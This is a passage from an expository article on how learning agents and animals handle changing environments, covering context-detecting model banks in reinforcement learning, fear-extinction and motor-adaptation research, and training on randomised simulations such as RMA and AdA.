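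Their own method, Context Q-learning, stores a table of action values for each context instead of a world model. In the example above, this reduces a billion numbers to 100,000. The method monitors the sequence of states and rewards, and switches to the next table when it detects a change. However, someone must specify the order of the contexts in advance, such as winter, summer, winter, summer. The method never checks which table fits, so if it misses one change between two alternating contexts, it will use the wrong table until another detection error corrects it. In one test, its detector raised no false alarms but missed a quarter of the changes.

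Context Q-learning collected 366 points in the test with one change, 78 more than ordinary Q-learning. The first context never returned, so none of that gain came from remembering it. In a run twice as long, where the environment alternated between two contexts, the gain was 79 points. This is weak evidence that recalling the old tables helped, especially because the results varied by more than that from run to run.

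### A change detector for each model

Two of RLCD's developers later extended the idea to neural networks in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021). Their method, MBCD ("model-based RL context detection"), gives each context its own replay buffer, policy and group of five networks, so the agent doesn't have to retrain its behaviour when a context returns.

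MBCD keeps a CUSUM score for every stored model $k$, comparing that model's prediction with the active model's:

$$W_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; W_k + \ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\text{active}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the next state and reward. If another model keeps assigning a higher probability to the observed $x$ than the current model does, its score rises, and MBCD switches to it when the score passes a threshold. This is a multivariate form of CUSUM because the networks predict many variables at once.

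MBCD has no model of a new context to compare with the active one, so it uses a hypothetical model whose predictions are always off by a fixed number of standard deviations, $\delta$. At each step, every variable changes the score for "new context" by $(z^2 - \delta^2)/2$, where $z$ is the active model's error in standard deviations. The main experiment used $\delta = 2$ and 18 variables. In a familiar context, $z^2$ averages 1, so the score would fall by about 27 per step, but it can't go below zero and stays there. If a fault makes the errors three times as large, the score rises by about 45 per step and passes the threshold of 100 on the third step.

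By the same calculation, a change that makes the errors only one and a half times as large never produces a new model, which makes near-duplicate models less likely. In one experiment, MBCD used the same model for calm and windy conditions, and Alegre and colleagues found that this reduced the reward only slightly.

The threshold of 100 corresponds to one false alarm in about 10<sup>43</sup> steps, but only if the networks' probabilities are accurate. The proof that CUSUM detects changes as fast as possible also assumes that the agent knows both distributions. MBCD learns them, so in each new context it waits until the five networks roughly agree before it looks for another change.

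Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with joint faults, wind and changes in the target speed. They compared it with MBPO, a similar method that has only one model and one policy. The two methods did about equally well while the first three contexts were new. MBCD did better after about 160,000 steps, when conditions like the earlier ones returned. It identified them within a few steps and performed almost as well as possible, while MBPO was still averaging over contexts. In another test, the context changed every 25 steps after an initial training period, and MBCD performed nearly as well as an agent that had the best policy for each context and was given immediate notice of every change.

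MBPO is a weak baseline here because it trains on old and new records together. An agent that deletes outdated records, like Yang's, might have recovered faster from each change, but it would still have had to relearn the contexts that returned.

### An old context or a new one?

RLCD and MBCD create a new model when an error passes a threshold. The alternative is to give "new context" a probability of its own and compare it with the probabilities of the old ones. A common rule for this is the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one. For an agent, the tables are contexts and the customers are blocks of experience. As *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) states the rule, the probabilities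 for block $n$ are

$$P(\text{context } k) = \frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new context}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of earlier blocks from context $k$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily the agent creates new contexts. The more blocks a context has, the more it attracts. The agent then multiplies each of these prior probabilities by the probability that the context's model gives to the new block, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

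Suppose the delivery robot has two models. Model A has a slip rate of 10% and 80 blocks, model B has a slip rate of 50% and 20 blocks, and $\alpha$ is 1. The prior weights are therefore 80 for model A, 20 for model B and 1 for a new context. The robot treats all slip rates as equally likely in a new context.

| | Model A | Model B | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Probability of a given sequence with 4 slips in 10 moves | 0.000053 | 0.00098 | 0.00043 |
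| Result after 4 slips in 10 moves | 18% | 81% | 2% |
| Result after 18 slips in 20 moves | about 0% | 7% | 93% |

Four slips in ten moves are about eight times more likely under a new model than under model A, but A's prior weight is 80 times larger than the new model's. The slips are even more likely under model B, so the robot uses B. After 18 slips in 20 moves, neither A nor B is plausible, so the robot creates a new model.

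A slip rate between those of the two stored models is harder to recognise as new. If the true rate is 30%, then after 12 slips in 40 moves, B has a probability of 68% and a new model only 16%. After 24 slips in 80 moves, the new model's probability rises to 82%.

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) applies this rule to neural networks in a method called MOLe. A network trained from scratch learns too slowly to match the existing ones after a few observations, so MOLe starts each network from weights trained on many related tasks specifically so that a little further training is enough.

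At each step, MOLe calculates the probability of every stored network from its recent predictions and its prior weight. It then gives each network one small training update, scaled by that probability, so the most probable network learns most. It also trains a candidate network from the starting weights and adds it to the collection if it is more probable than all the others. MOLe trains and judges the candidate on different data to keep the comparison fair. The agent then plans with the network that best predicts the latest data.

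When Half-Cheetah ran over changing slopes, MOLe kept a single network, although people might have labelled uphill and downhill as separate contexts. One network was enough because the starting weights already made it easy to adapt from one slope to another. When motor faults came and went every 500 steps, MOLe created separate networks and recognised old conditions when they returned.

The clearest evidence that separate networks helped comes from a six-legged robot whose legs stopped working at intervals. A version with one continually trained network did worse the second and third times the robot returned to normal, while MOLe improved with each return. When a fault was permanent, the single network also did well. Nagabandi and colleagues tested these methods only in simulation, starting with weights trained on related slopes and faults.

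### The costs of a model bank

Keeping many models can require more computation than an agent can spare, even when they fit easily in memory. Based on the published dimensions, each Half-Cheetah network in MOLe has about half a million weights, so 100 of them would take up only about 200 megabytes. But MOLe checks and updates every network at every step, so 100 networks need about 100 times as much computation as one. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fitting the models, working out which applies and planning with them as reasons such methods need more and more computation.

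The survey describes HyperCRL as one remedy. It uses a single network of fixed size to generate the weights of a separate model for each context. This limits memory use, but the network may eventually run out of capacity for new contexts.

Training also uses resources. Lahmer, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Context Adaptation in Cost-Aware Continual Learning*, studied mobile networks where the learning system shares bandwidth with customers. Their method keeps earlier models in a central memory and adjusts how much of the network's capacity goes to training. Recalling a model that still fits leaves more capacity for customers.

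#### Too many models, with too little data

Near-duplicate models divide up the data. If the robot splits 1,000 moves on the same floor equally among four models, the typical error of each estimated slip rate is twice what it would be with one model. The Chinese restaurant process discourages duplicates by favouring large contexts, but it doesn't rule them out. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot expects from the prior alone about five contexts after 100 blocks and ten after 10,000, even if the building has only had two polishes.

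One remedy is to group similar experience before training separate models. Padakandla describes an algorithm called CECE that assigns each episode to one of a known number of contexts by comparing transition probabilities. She objects that this measure ignores rewards, so it could group episodes that call for quiet deliveries with episodes that call for fast ones. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, the statistical model behind the Chinese restaurant process, to infer the number of groups from the agent's experience instead of fixing it in advance, though someone still has to choose $\alpha$.

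Even when the contexts truly differ, separate models have to relearn whatever the contexts have in common. When MBCD encounters a new target speed, it copies only the old policy and starts a new dynamics model with an empty buffer, even though the robot's body moves exactly as before. Alegre and colleagues left further transfer between contexts to future work. Alver and colleagues' shared network with separate output sections avoids some of this relearning, but the designer has to decide which parts to share.

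Several recent papers propose looking for structure that contexts or tasks share. *Before We Adapt* (2026) divides each context into a behavioural part and a physical part. After a physical change, the agent can reuse what it knows about behaviour if that still holds, and it needs to learn something new only when the behavioural structure is unfamiliar. *Continually Evolving Skill Knowledge in Vision Language Action Model* (2025) gives robot tasks a common set of skills, which each task combines in different proportions. For the delivery robot, "turn a corner" could be a skill shared by the winter and summer models.

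*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) describes an agent that keeps one abstract schema and a growing set of mappings that connect it to particular surroundings. The agent adds a mapping when the existing ones explain its observations too poorly, and it can reuse an old one when the same conditions return. This approach requires the different surroundings to share a common pattern.

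#### Switching too late or too often

An agent has to use the wrong model for a while before it has enough evidence to switch. MBCD can use a threshold of 100 because it gets evidence from 18 variables at once. The delivery robot gets about 0.154 nats of evidence per move after a change from 10% to 30%, so with the same threshold it would need about 650 moves, or 23 deliveries, even if it had already stored the correct model.

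Stored models can also help the agent choose what to test. Taposh Banerjee and colleagues proposed a method with two thresholds for the evidence that the environment has changed. Above the lower threshold, the agent chooses the actions on which the old and new models disagree most. Above the higher threshold, it switches policy. A robot that suspected a new polish on the tiles would first drive on them to check. The method requires complete models of both contexts and carefully chosen thresholds. In tests by Padakandla and colleagues, the same thresholds detected 80% of the changes in an environment with five states but none in one with eight.

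The Chinese restaurant process has the opposite problem, because it ignores the order of the blocks. Suppose the robot is on the floor with a 50% slip rate and judges each block of ten moves separately. About one block in six has three slips or fewer, and the robot then switches to model A, which has four times B's prior weight, even though the polish doesn't change every ten moves. If the robot instead assumes a 95% chance that the context stays the same from one block to the next, and it was sure of B before, B is still favored by about 39 to 1 after three slips in ten. Hidden-mode Markov decision processes, which Padakandla reviews, represent such switches explicitly, but the methods for solving them require known models of the contexts and a lot of computation.

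How long it takes to identify a context also affects whether a library is useful. *Library of Hands* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and stores a small map for each "hand" the agent has used. With a world model that gave less accurate readings of the current hand, the library scored 10 to 17 percentage points higher than a single memory that the agent kept rewriting. With two world models that gave more accurate readings, the single memory did about as well in five of six comparisons, because one block of readings was enough to identify the hand again. Very noisy readings corrupted the stored maps. A library was therefore most useful when a hand took several readings to identify but each reading was accurate enough to store a correct map. This pattern comes from an analysis chosen after the results were seen, so it needs a separate test.

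#### Drift that never forms contexts

A model bank works best when conditions stay the same for a while and later return. If wear raises the slip rate from 10% to 30% by one percentage point a week, there are no separate contexts to find. A robot that stored a model at every five-point increase would end up with five models, and the nearest one could still be off by as much as 2.5 points. The single estimate from recent moves, described earlier, needs no stored models and has a typical error of about one point while the rate is near 10%.

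The robot could also let its active model keep learning, as MOLe does. The model would then adapt to the wear, but by the time the wear reached 30%, the model would no longer describe the freshly polished floor. Saving a copy before the wear began would solve this, if the robot could tell when that was.

The 2025 survey also describes methods that don't divide experience into contexts, so they don't need to find the boundaries between them. 3RL combines replay with a network that has a memory of recent events. Continual-Dreamer trains one world model on a sample of everything the agent has experienced, but that sample also contains outdated records.

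## How do people choose between revising a model and starting a new one?

Psychologists can't count the models in a person's or a rat's memory, as an engineer can with a robot, so they have to infer what a learner has kept from how it behaves after a change. Much of the evidence comes from fears that seemed to have disappeared and then returned.

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone a few times and gets a mild foot shock each time the tone ends. It soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone without shocks until the rat stops freezing, a procedure psychologists call extinction.

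The rat's fear often comes back, which should not happen if the rat has simply corrected its old prediction. The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* lists three triggers: the passage of time (spontaneous recovery), a move to a different place (renewal) and a shock without the tone (reinstatement). A common explanation is that the rat keeps its memory of the shocks and forms a new memory in which the tone is harmless.

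### Stopping the shocks gradually

In 2010, Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed that animals infer hidden causes behind what they observe and store a separate memory for each cause. A hidden cause is much like a context in a robot's model bank, and the theory uses the same Chinese restaurant process to weigh old causes against a new one. When shocks stop abruptly, the rat's predictions fail badly several times in a row, so it infers a new cause. It stores what it learns about the now harmless tone in a new memory, which leaves the old one intact.

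If so, smaller errors should lead the rat to revise the old memory instead. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 47 rats in one experiment and 32 in another. Each rat first heard three tones that ended in a shock. The next day it heard 24 tones. One group received no more shocks, a "gradual" group received five at growing intervals, and a "reverse" group five at shrinking intervals. For every group, the last nine tones came without a shock.

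In one experiment, the rats heard the tone again a month later. In the other, they received two shocks without the tone and heard the tone the next day. The table shows how much of the tone's duration the rats spent freezing at the end of extinction and in the later test.

| Group | Tones with a shock | End of extinction | A month later | End of extinction | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
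| Standard | None | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, so the order must have made the difference. A rough calculation suggests why. The gradual group's last two shocks were five tones apart. If shocks had continued at that rate, nine harmless tones in a row would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The reverse group's last two shocks were two tones apart. At that rate, the same run would occur about 0.2% of the time, so it is much stronger evidence of a change. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs an addition like this, because it doesn't yet represent how the frequency of shocks changes over time.

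The effect was large after the two extra shocks, though the standard group in that experiment had only eight rats. After a month the effect was small (22% against 28%). *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) also corrected an analysis error and reported that freezing had risen the day after extinction in the gradual and reverse groups, but not in the standard group. So gradual extinction worked less well at first and better later.

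Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks instead of spacing them out. They trained rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamps, cut the strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days, and then stopped the shocks. Across six experiments, they compared 46 of these rats with 47 that had gone straight to tones without shocks. Two or three weeks later, the gradual group froze about 0.9 standard deviations less. Each experiment had about eight rats per group, and several of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

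The same weak shocks in a scrambled order didn't help, and neither did a sudden drop to the weakest shock. This fits the idea that the size of each step matters. (An earlier study of rabbits had also weakened the unpleasant stimulus gradually, and their response still recovered between sessions.)

Kennedy and colleagues also found that gradual extinction left *more* fear than abrupt extinction when they trained the rats in a different box or waited three weeks before beginning extinction. The model they were testing, from *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, had predicted that neither change would matter. They suggest that the unfamiliar setting increased the rat's prediction error, causing it to start a new memory. The weaker shocks would then have gone into that memory too, leaving the rat with two memories of a dangerous tone.

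### Weaker evidence in people

Gradual extinction would be useful in treating phobias if it worked in people, but the results so far are poor. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) showed 108 people pictures of a fish and a bird, paired one of them with an unpleasant electrical stimulus, and copied the extinction schedules used with rats. By the end of extinction, people in the gradual and reverse groups still responded more to the picture that had been paired with the stimulus, so the experiment couldn't show whether extinguished fear would return. Wang and colleagues suspect that some participants worked out the pattern of shocks and kept expecting another.

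Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work includes three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in total, that found no benefit from gradual extinction. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, had reported a benefit in a study of 31 people, where the gradual extinction group startled less at the next day's test. They also reported that the groups hadn't differed during extinction. Wang and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that the groups already differed in startle by the end of extinction.

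One difficulty is that measures of human fear give conflicting results. In *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, fear returned in people's ratings, shock expectations and startle responses, but not in skin sweating, one of Wang's two main measures.

Another method of revising the old memory has also replicated poorly. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a reminder can lead an animal to infer that the old cause is active again, which makes that memory modifiable. Researchers have tried reminding people by showing them the threatening picture once, without a shock, ten minutes before extinction. An early experiment found that this made extinction last longer. But *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later studies found the effect, and that in a study of 244 people, fear returned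 with or without the reminder.

### One memory can also produce a returning fear

The return of fear doesn't prove that an animal has two memories. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* uses a standard learning rule with one association for each cue, but counts the room as a cue. Suppose that after extinction the tone still adds 0.5 to the rat's expectation of a shock and the room subtracts 0.5. The rat expects no shock and stays calm. In another room, nothing cancels the tone's 0.5, so the fear returns. Gershman's rats stayed in the same box throughout, so this explanation would need another cue, such as elapsed time, in place of the room.

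Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint, propose that the animal stores a single memory that runs backwards. It remembers how often a tone came before a reward, and works out from this how often a reward will follow the tone:

$$P(\text{reward after tone}) = P(\text{tone before reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{tone})}$$

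If a mouse hears ten tones and receives five rewards, each after a tone, its backward memory (the share of rewards that followed a tone) is 1. Multiplying this by the ratio of rewards to tones, 5/10, gives a predicted 50% chance of reward after a tone. When the rewards stop, the ratio falls to zero and the mouse stops responding. But the backward memory stays at 1, because only a reward can update it, so the mouse responds again once rewards resume. Giving rewards without the tone before them erases the memory.

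Jeong and colleagues tested this on mice that had learned to expect sugar water half the time after either of two tones, A and B. For five days, some of the mice heard only tone A and got no sugar water. They then had sessions with only tone B, which still led to sugar water half the time. If the mice had stored A's old meaning in another context during those five days, the later sessions with B shouldn't have affected it. The experimenters then put B through ordinary extinction too, before restoring the original rules. The mice relearned A more slowly than B, as the backward account predicts.

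In another group, Jeong and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons whenever a reward arrived after B, and these mice kept their memory of A. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the brain activity directly. But the backward formula doesn't obviously explain Gershman's rats. The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, all after a tone, and the formula doesn't include the order of the shocks. In its simple form, neither theory explains both experiments.

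### Three or four strategies at a time

A person may have to distinguish many sets of conditions. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, describe how people do this with strategies, each of which links situations to actions and expected outcomes. A strategy therefore combines a policy with a small world model. In their account, a person keeps track of a few strategies and repeats these steps:

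1. After each outcome, the person updates the probability that each of these strategies suits the current conditions. Some probability remains for the possibility that none does.
2. If one strategy is more likely to be right than wrong, the person uses it and adjusts it with experience. This can mean returning to an old one.
3. If no strategy passes that test, the person creates a provisional one from a blend of strategies in long-term memory.
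4. The person keeps the provisional strategy if it proves reliable, and drops it if an older one becomes reliable first.

Suppose the probability that the current strategy fits the situation falls from 80% to 35%, while two others have probabilities of 30% and 15%. MOLe, the model bank described earlier, would keep using the best of its stored networks. In Collins and Koechlin's account, a person would start a new strategy, because even the best candidate is more likely to be wrong than right.

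Collins and Koechlin conclude that people can monitor three or four strategies at once. This limit would spare people from checking a hundred models after every observation. They estimated it by fitting computer models to people's choices, so it depends on the rest of their account being roughly correct.

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014), in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, used brain imaging to look for these calculations. They identified two networks in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. Activity in one, along the midline, followed the reliability of the current strategy, as calculated by the model. Activity in the other, which runs from the front tip of the brain to the sides, followed the reliability of two or three alternatives. These correlations can't show that the brain performs the model's calculations, or that people would choose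 differently without that activity.

The researchers also concluded that only humans can make inferences about several strategies at once and switch directly to an alternative, according to Medical Xpress' *Upfront and personal* (2014). They based this on their view that the front tip of the prefrontal cortex is specific to humans, and their experiment didn't compare species. *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (Koechlin, 2014) developed the idea into a theory in which rodents judge only the strategy they are using. That is hard to reconcile with the hidden-cause theory, in which a rat weighs the old cause against the new one whenever it hears the tone.

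### Inferring the context of a movement

People also have to choose a model when they move. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* describes someone about to lift an object of unknown weight, who uses its size and texture to decide whether to treat it as heavy or light. If the person wrongly guesses that it is heavy, they could revise their memory for heavy objects, switch to the one for light objects or form a new one.

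Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that a single calculation determines both how people revise existing memories and when they start new ones. Their model, COIN (from "contextual inference"), keeps an estimate of the outside force for each context. After every movement, it calculates the probability of each context, including one not encountered before. Like MOLe, it then updates every memory in proportion to that probability. The next movement compensates for the average of all the estimates, weighted in the same way.

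Behaviour can therefore change without any change in memory. Suppose a person has learned that a machine sometimes pushes the hand left with a force of 10 and sometimes right with a force of 10. If both seem equally likely, the two estimates cancel and the person doesn't compensate. If a cue makes the leftward push 80% likely, the person compensates for a leftward force of 6. This would look like rapid learning to an observer, although neither memory has changed.

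The review *Structuring the World* lists several findings that theories of this kind explain. People relearn a force faster than they first learned it, and learning one force slows the learning of its opposite. Movements also show spontaneous recovery. If people learn one force for a long time and then its opposite briefly, their compensation for the first force later returns by itself. Scientists usually explain this recovery with two processes, according to a release from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. One learns and forgets quickly and the other does both slowly, so the slow memory affects movement again once the fast one fades. COIN's explanation is that the person comes to believe the original context has returned.

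COIN also predicted effects that nobody had tested. One is evoked recovery, in which a brief return of the original force brings back the old compensation. Another is that how much people learn from a single movement depends on which context they think they are in. Heald and colleagues confirmed both in experiments. Confirmed predictions are better evidence than a fit to known results, but these concern behaviour, and nobody has observed the separate memories directly.

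Simpler theories explain some of the same behaviour. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* treats cues for a movement like the tone in a fear-conditioning experiment. It notes that the basic version of this theory can't explain spontaneous recovery or faster relearning. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, from 2026, borrows from control engineering. Its model, like COIN, updates several internal processes in parallel, but it doesn't assign probabilities to contexts. Some of these processes may not show in behaviour until later.

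Comparisons between such models also depend on how researchers apply them. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* had to simulate a one-minute break in COIN as 15 trials without feedback. A different number of trials would produce a different amount of forgetting.

### Learning faster when the world is unstable

In many experiments, people have to track a single quantity, such as the chance that an option pays off. A simple learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of each prediction error. That fraction is the learning rate. A rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest observation, and a rate of 1 moves it all the way.

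Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues found in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007) that people use higher learning rates when the chances of reward change often, and that they judge this volatility about as well as an ideal statistician. A model that estimated volatility predicted 87% of choices, compared with 85% for a model with one fixed learning rate per person and 86% for a model with two rates per person. The margins are small, but the volatility model needed no parameters for individual differences in learning, while the other two needed 18 and 36.

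Other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate of 20 people rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with a little and 0.75 with a lot. *Affective bias as a rational response* found that people can also adjust selectively, learning faster from wins when wins were volatile and from losses when losses were volatile. This resembles a robot resetting its slip rate for one stretch of floor and keeping its rates for the others.

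The learning rate can also jump after one surprising outcome. Matthew Nassar and colleagues showed this in 2010 with people who had to predict the next number in a series whose average sometimes changed abruptly. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a model of this kind, in which the learning rate is

$$\alpha = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\tau.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the probability that a changepoint has just occurred, and $\tau$ reflects how unsure the person still is of the current average. For example, suppose the numbers run from 0 to 300 and normally scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10. A change has a one in ten chance of happening at each step, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

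| Prediction error | Probability of a changepoint | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.11 |
| 30 | 46% | 0.51 |
| 40 | 97% | 0.97 |

The person barely adjusts the old estimate after an error of 10 but almost starts over after an error of 40. The adjustment increases smoothly between these two errors. Because the rule keeps only one estimate, it can't detect when an old average has returned. A high learning rate therefore isn't evidence that someone has started a separate model and kept the old one.

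The models may also assume more regularity than people show. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* objected in 2026 that many models assume learning always speeds up with surprise or volatility, and it describes healthy adults who update their beliefs in different ways. Volatility can also affect choices without changing the learning rate. The review *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* describes experiments in which volatility changed how much weight people and monkeys gave to the chance of a reward compared with its size. Researchers using a model that leaves out this effect could mistake it for a change in learning rate.

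### Possible signals in the brain

Behrens and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline, followed the estimated volatility when people saw each outcome. Like Donoso's result, this is a correlation with a quantity calculated from a model.

In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that two chemicals help the brain separate noise from change. Acetylcholine would signal expected uncertainty, such as when a floor is known to cause a slip on one move in ten. Noradrenaline would signal unexpected uncertainty, which suggests that the rules have changed. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* proposes a hypothetical circuit in which the anterior cingulate cortex sends signals to the brain's sources of both chemicals.

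Kennedy and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline may also cause the brain to start a new memory. The cells that release it respond when an expected outcome doesn't occur, and they connect to the hippocampus, where they can activate a new group of neurons. A gradual change might produce errors too small to trigger this response. This would explain the rats' behaviour, but the six experiments didn't measure or alter noradrenaline.

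Recordings from rats come closer to showing an old model being put aside. In 2012, Mattias Karlsson, Dougal Tervo and Alla Karpova recorded neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex while the rats' chances of reward changed. When a rat gave up its belief and began to explore, most of the recorded neurons changed their activity abruptly and together. The activity then stayed unstable, settling as the rat formed a new belief. An abrupt switch looks more like a restart than a series of small corrections. However, the recordings don't show whether the rat erased the old belief or stored it, and a switch to a remembered strategy could begin the same way.

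## Can one model be trained to cover changes in advance?

An engineer can also prepare the agent before the environment changes, by training it on many versions of the environment. If the delivery robot has practised in simulation on floors where its wheels slip on 0% to 50% of moves, it has already trained for a polish that makes them slip on 30%, so nobody has to correct or replace its model.

This kind of training can produce two different types of agent. One follows a single policy that works tolerably on every floor, without identifying which floor it is on. The other infers from its recent moves how slippery the floor is and chooses its route accordingly.

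### One policy for every floor

The simplest method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a network that locates objects in camera images. The simulated scenes had random, unrealistic textures, on the theory that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. Trained only on simulated images, the network located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

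Engineers apply the same idea to dynamics by varying quantities such as friction and mass. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first calibrate the simulator against the real machine, so that random variations around the calibrated settings include the real conditions. They then search for the policy with the highest average reward across all the simulated versions.

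A policy that is best on average can be a poor choice for the floor the robot is on. Suppose the delivery robot has no memory, so it must use the same route on every floor. If its training covers slip rates from 0% to 30% equally, the tiles take 23.8 moves on average and the carpeted detour takes 26. The robot therefore always takes the tiles, even though they take 2.6 moves more than the carpet when the slip rate is 30%. If the training range goes up to 50%, the tiles average 27.7 moves, so the robot always takes the carpet, which is 3.8 moves slower than the tiles on the original floor.

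Many policies trained on randomised simulations have a memory, usually a recurrent network, so they can gather information about the current conditions as they run. In practice, therefore, the two kinds of agent overlap.

### Working out which floor it is

A robot trained in advance, like one with stored models, only has to recognise the floor, which takes less evidence than measuring an unknown one. Suppose the robot knows at the start of the day that the slip rate is either 10% or 30%, and that both are equally likely. To be 95% sure which it is, the robot needs odds of 19 to 1, or 2.94 nats of evidence. If the rate is 30%, each move provides 0.154 nats on average, so the robot needs about 19 moves, which is less than one delivery. If the rate is 10%, it needs about 25. A robot with no prior knowledge of the slip rate would need about 81 moves to estimate it to within ten percentage points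 with the same confidence, and about 320 to get within five.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this advantage to help a four-legged robot walk on surfaces it had never met. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and it works in three stages:

1. In simulation, the policy learns to walk while friction, payload, motor strength and terrain vary. It is told the true conditions, which an encoder compresses from 17 numbers to eight.
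2. A second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and actions. The simulator supplies the right answers.
3. On the real robot, which has no access to the true conditions, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy uses it to choose actions. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

In the second stage, the simulated robot walks using the network's own estimates, which are bad at first. Otherwise the network would train only on smooth walking and would not learn what the data look like when the robot stumbles.

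Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with other methods in simulation, where conditions changed at random every 100 steps on average, or about once a second.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions (domain randomisation) | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values instead of the eight numbers | 56.5% |
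| Searches for the best eight numbers by trial, using 40,000 samples | 41.7% |

RMA closed about four-fifths of the gap between the policy without information about the conditions and the policy with it. Kumar and colleagues describe the policy without it as very conservative, which fits the delivery robot's tendency to choose the carpet. The method that searched for suitable settings by trial did worst because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt.

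They also wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and tested it on an oily plastic sheet, which is close to a newly polished floor. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In the run they plotted, two of the eight numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while the surface was slippery.

RMA estimates the conditions but doesn't predict what will happen next, so it isn't a world model. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a model used for planning. One network, the context encoder, summarises the latest transitions as a short list of numbers. Another predicts the next state from the current state, the action and that summary. During training, the summary must also help predict several steps ahead and work out the previous state from the next one. This makes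 the encoder less likely to store details that help with only one kind of prediction.

The separate encoder seems to matter. For a simulated running robot whose body mass varied, adding the encoder to an existing planning method nearly doubled the reward under familiar conditions. Feeding the same recent transitions to a simple predictor without an encoder brought no improvement.

### Adapting through memory alone

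In RMA, engineers decide in advance which conditions will vary and supply the correct values during training. Meta-learning doesn't require them to supply those values. The agent trains on a very large number of tasks and is rewarded for doing well after a few attempts at each, so it has to learn how to find out what matters in a task.

The best-known example is AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in simulated 3D rooms full of coloured objects, with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. Each task has its own rules, some of which are hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear.

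In training, AdA gets up to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The room resets between attempts but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can use what it learned in a failed attempt to earn reward in a later one. Training therefore favours weights that make the agent explore first and then use what it has found. An automatic curriculum concentrates on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, because most random tasks are too easy or too hard for it to learn anything from.

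After training, the weights stay fixed and only the contents of the memory change. On new tasks written by hand, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. Adaptation depended on the type of memory, as a plain recurrent network failed to adapt but networks that could access individual past moments succeeded.

However, the rules of each AdA task stay the same across all attempts, and the agent's memory is wiped before the next task, so it never has to detect that a rule it has learned no longer holds. The new tasks also combine the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. AdA's results are therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn a new environment quickly without changing its weights, but weaker evidence that it can cope when a familiar environment changes.

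### How much variety, and how long a memory

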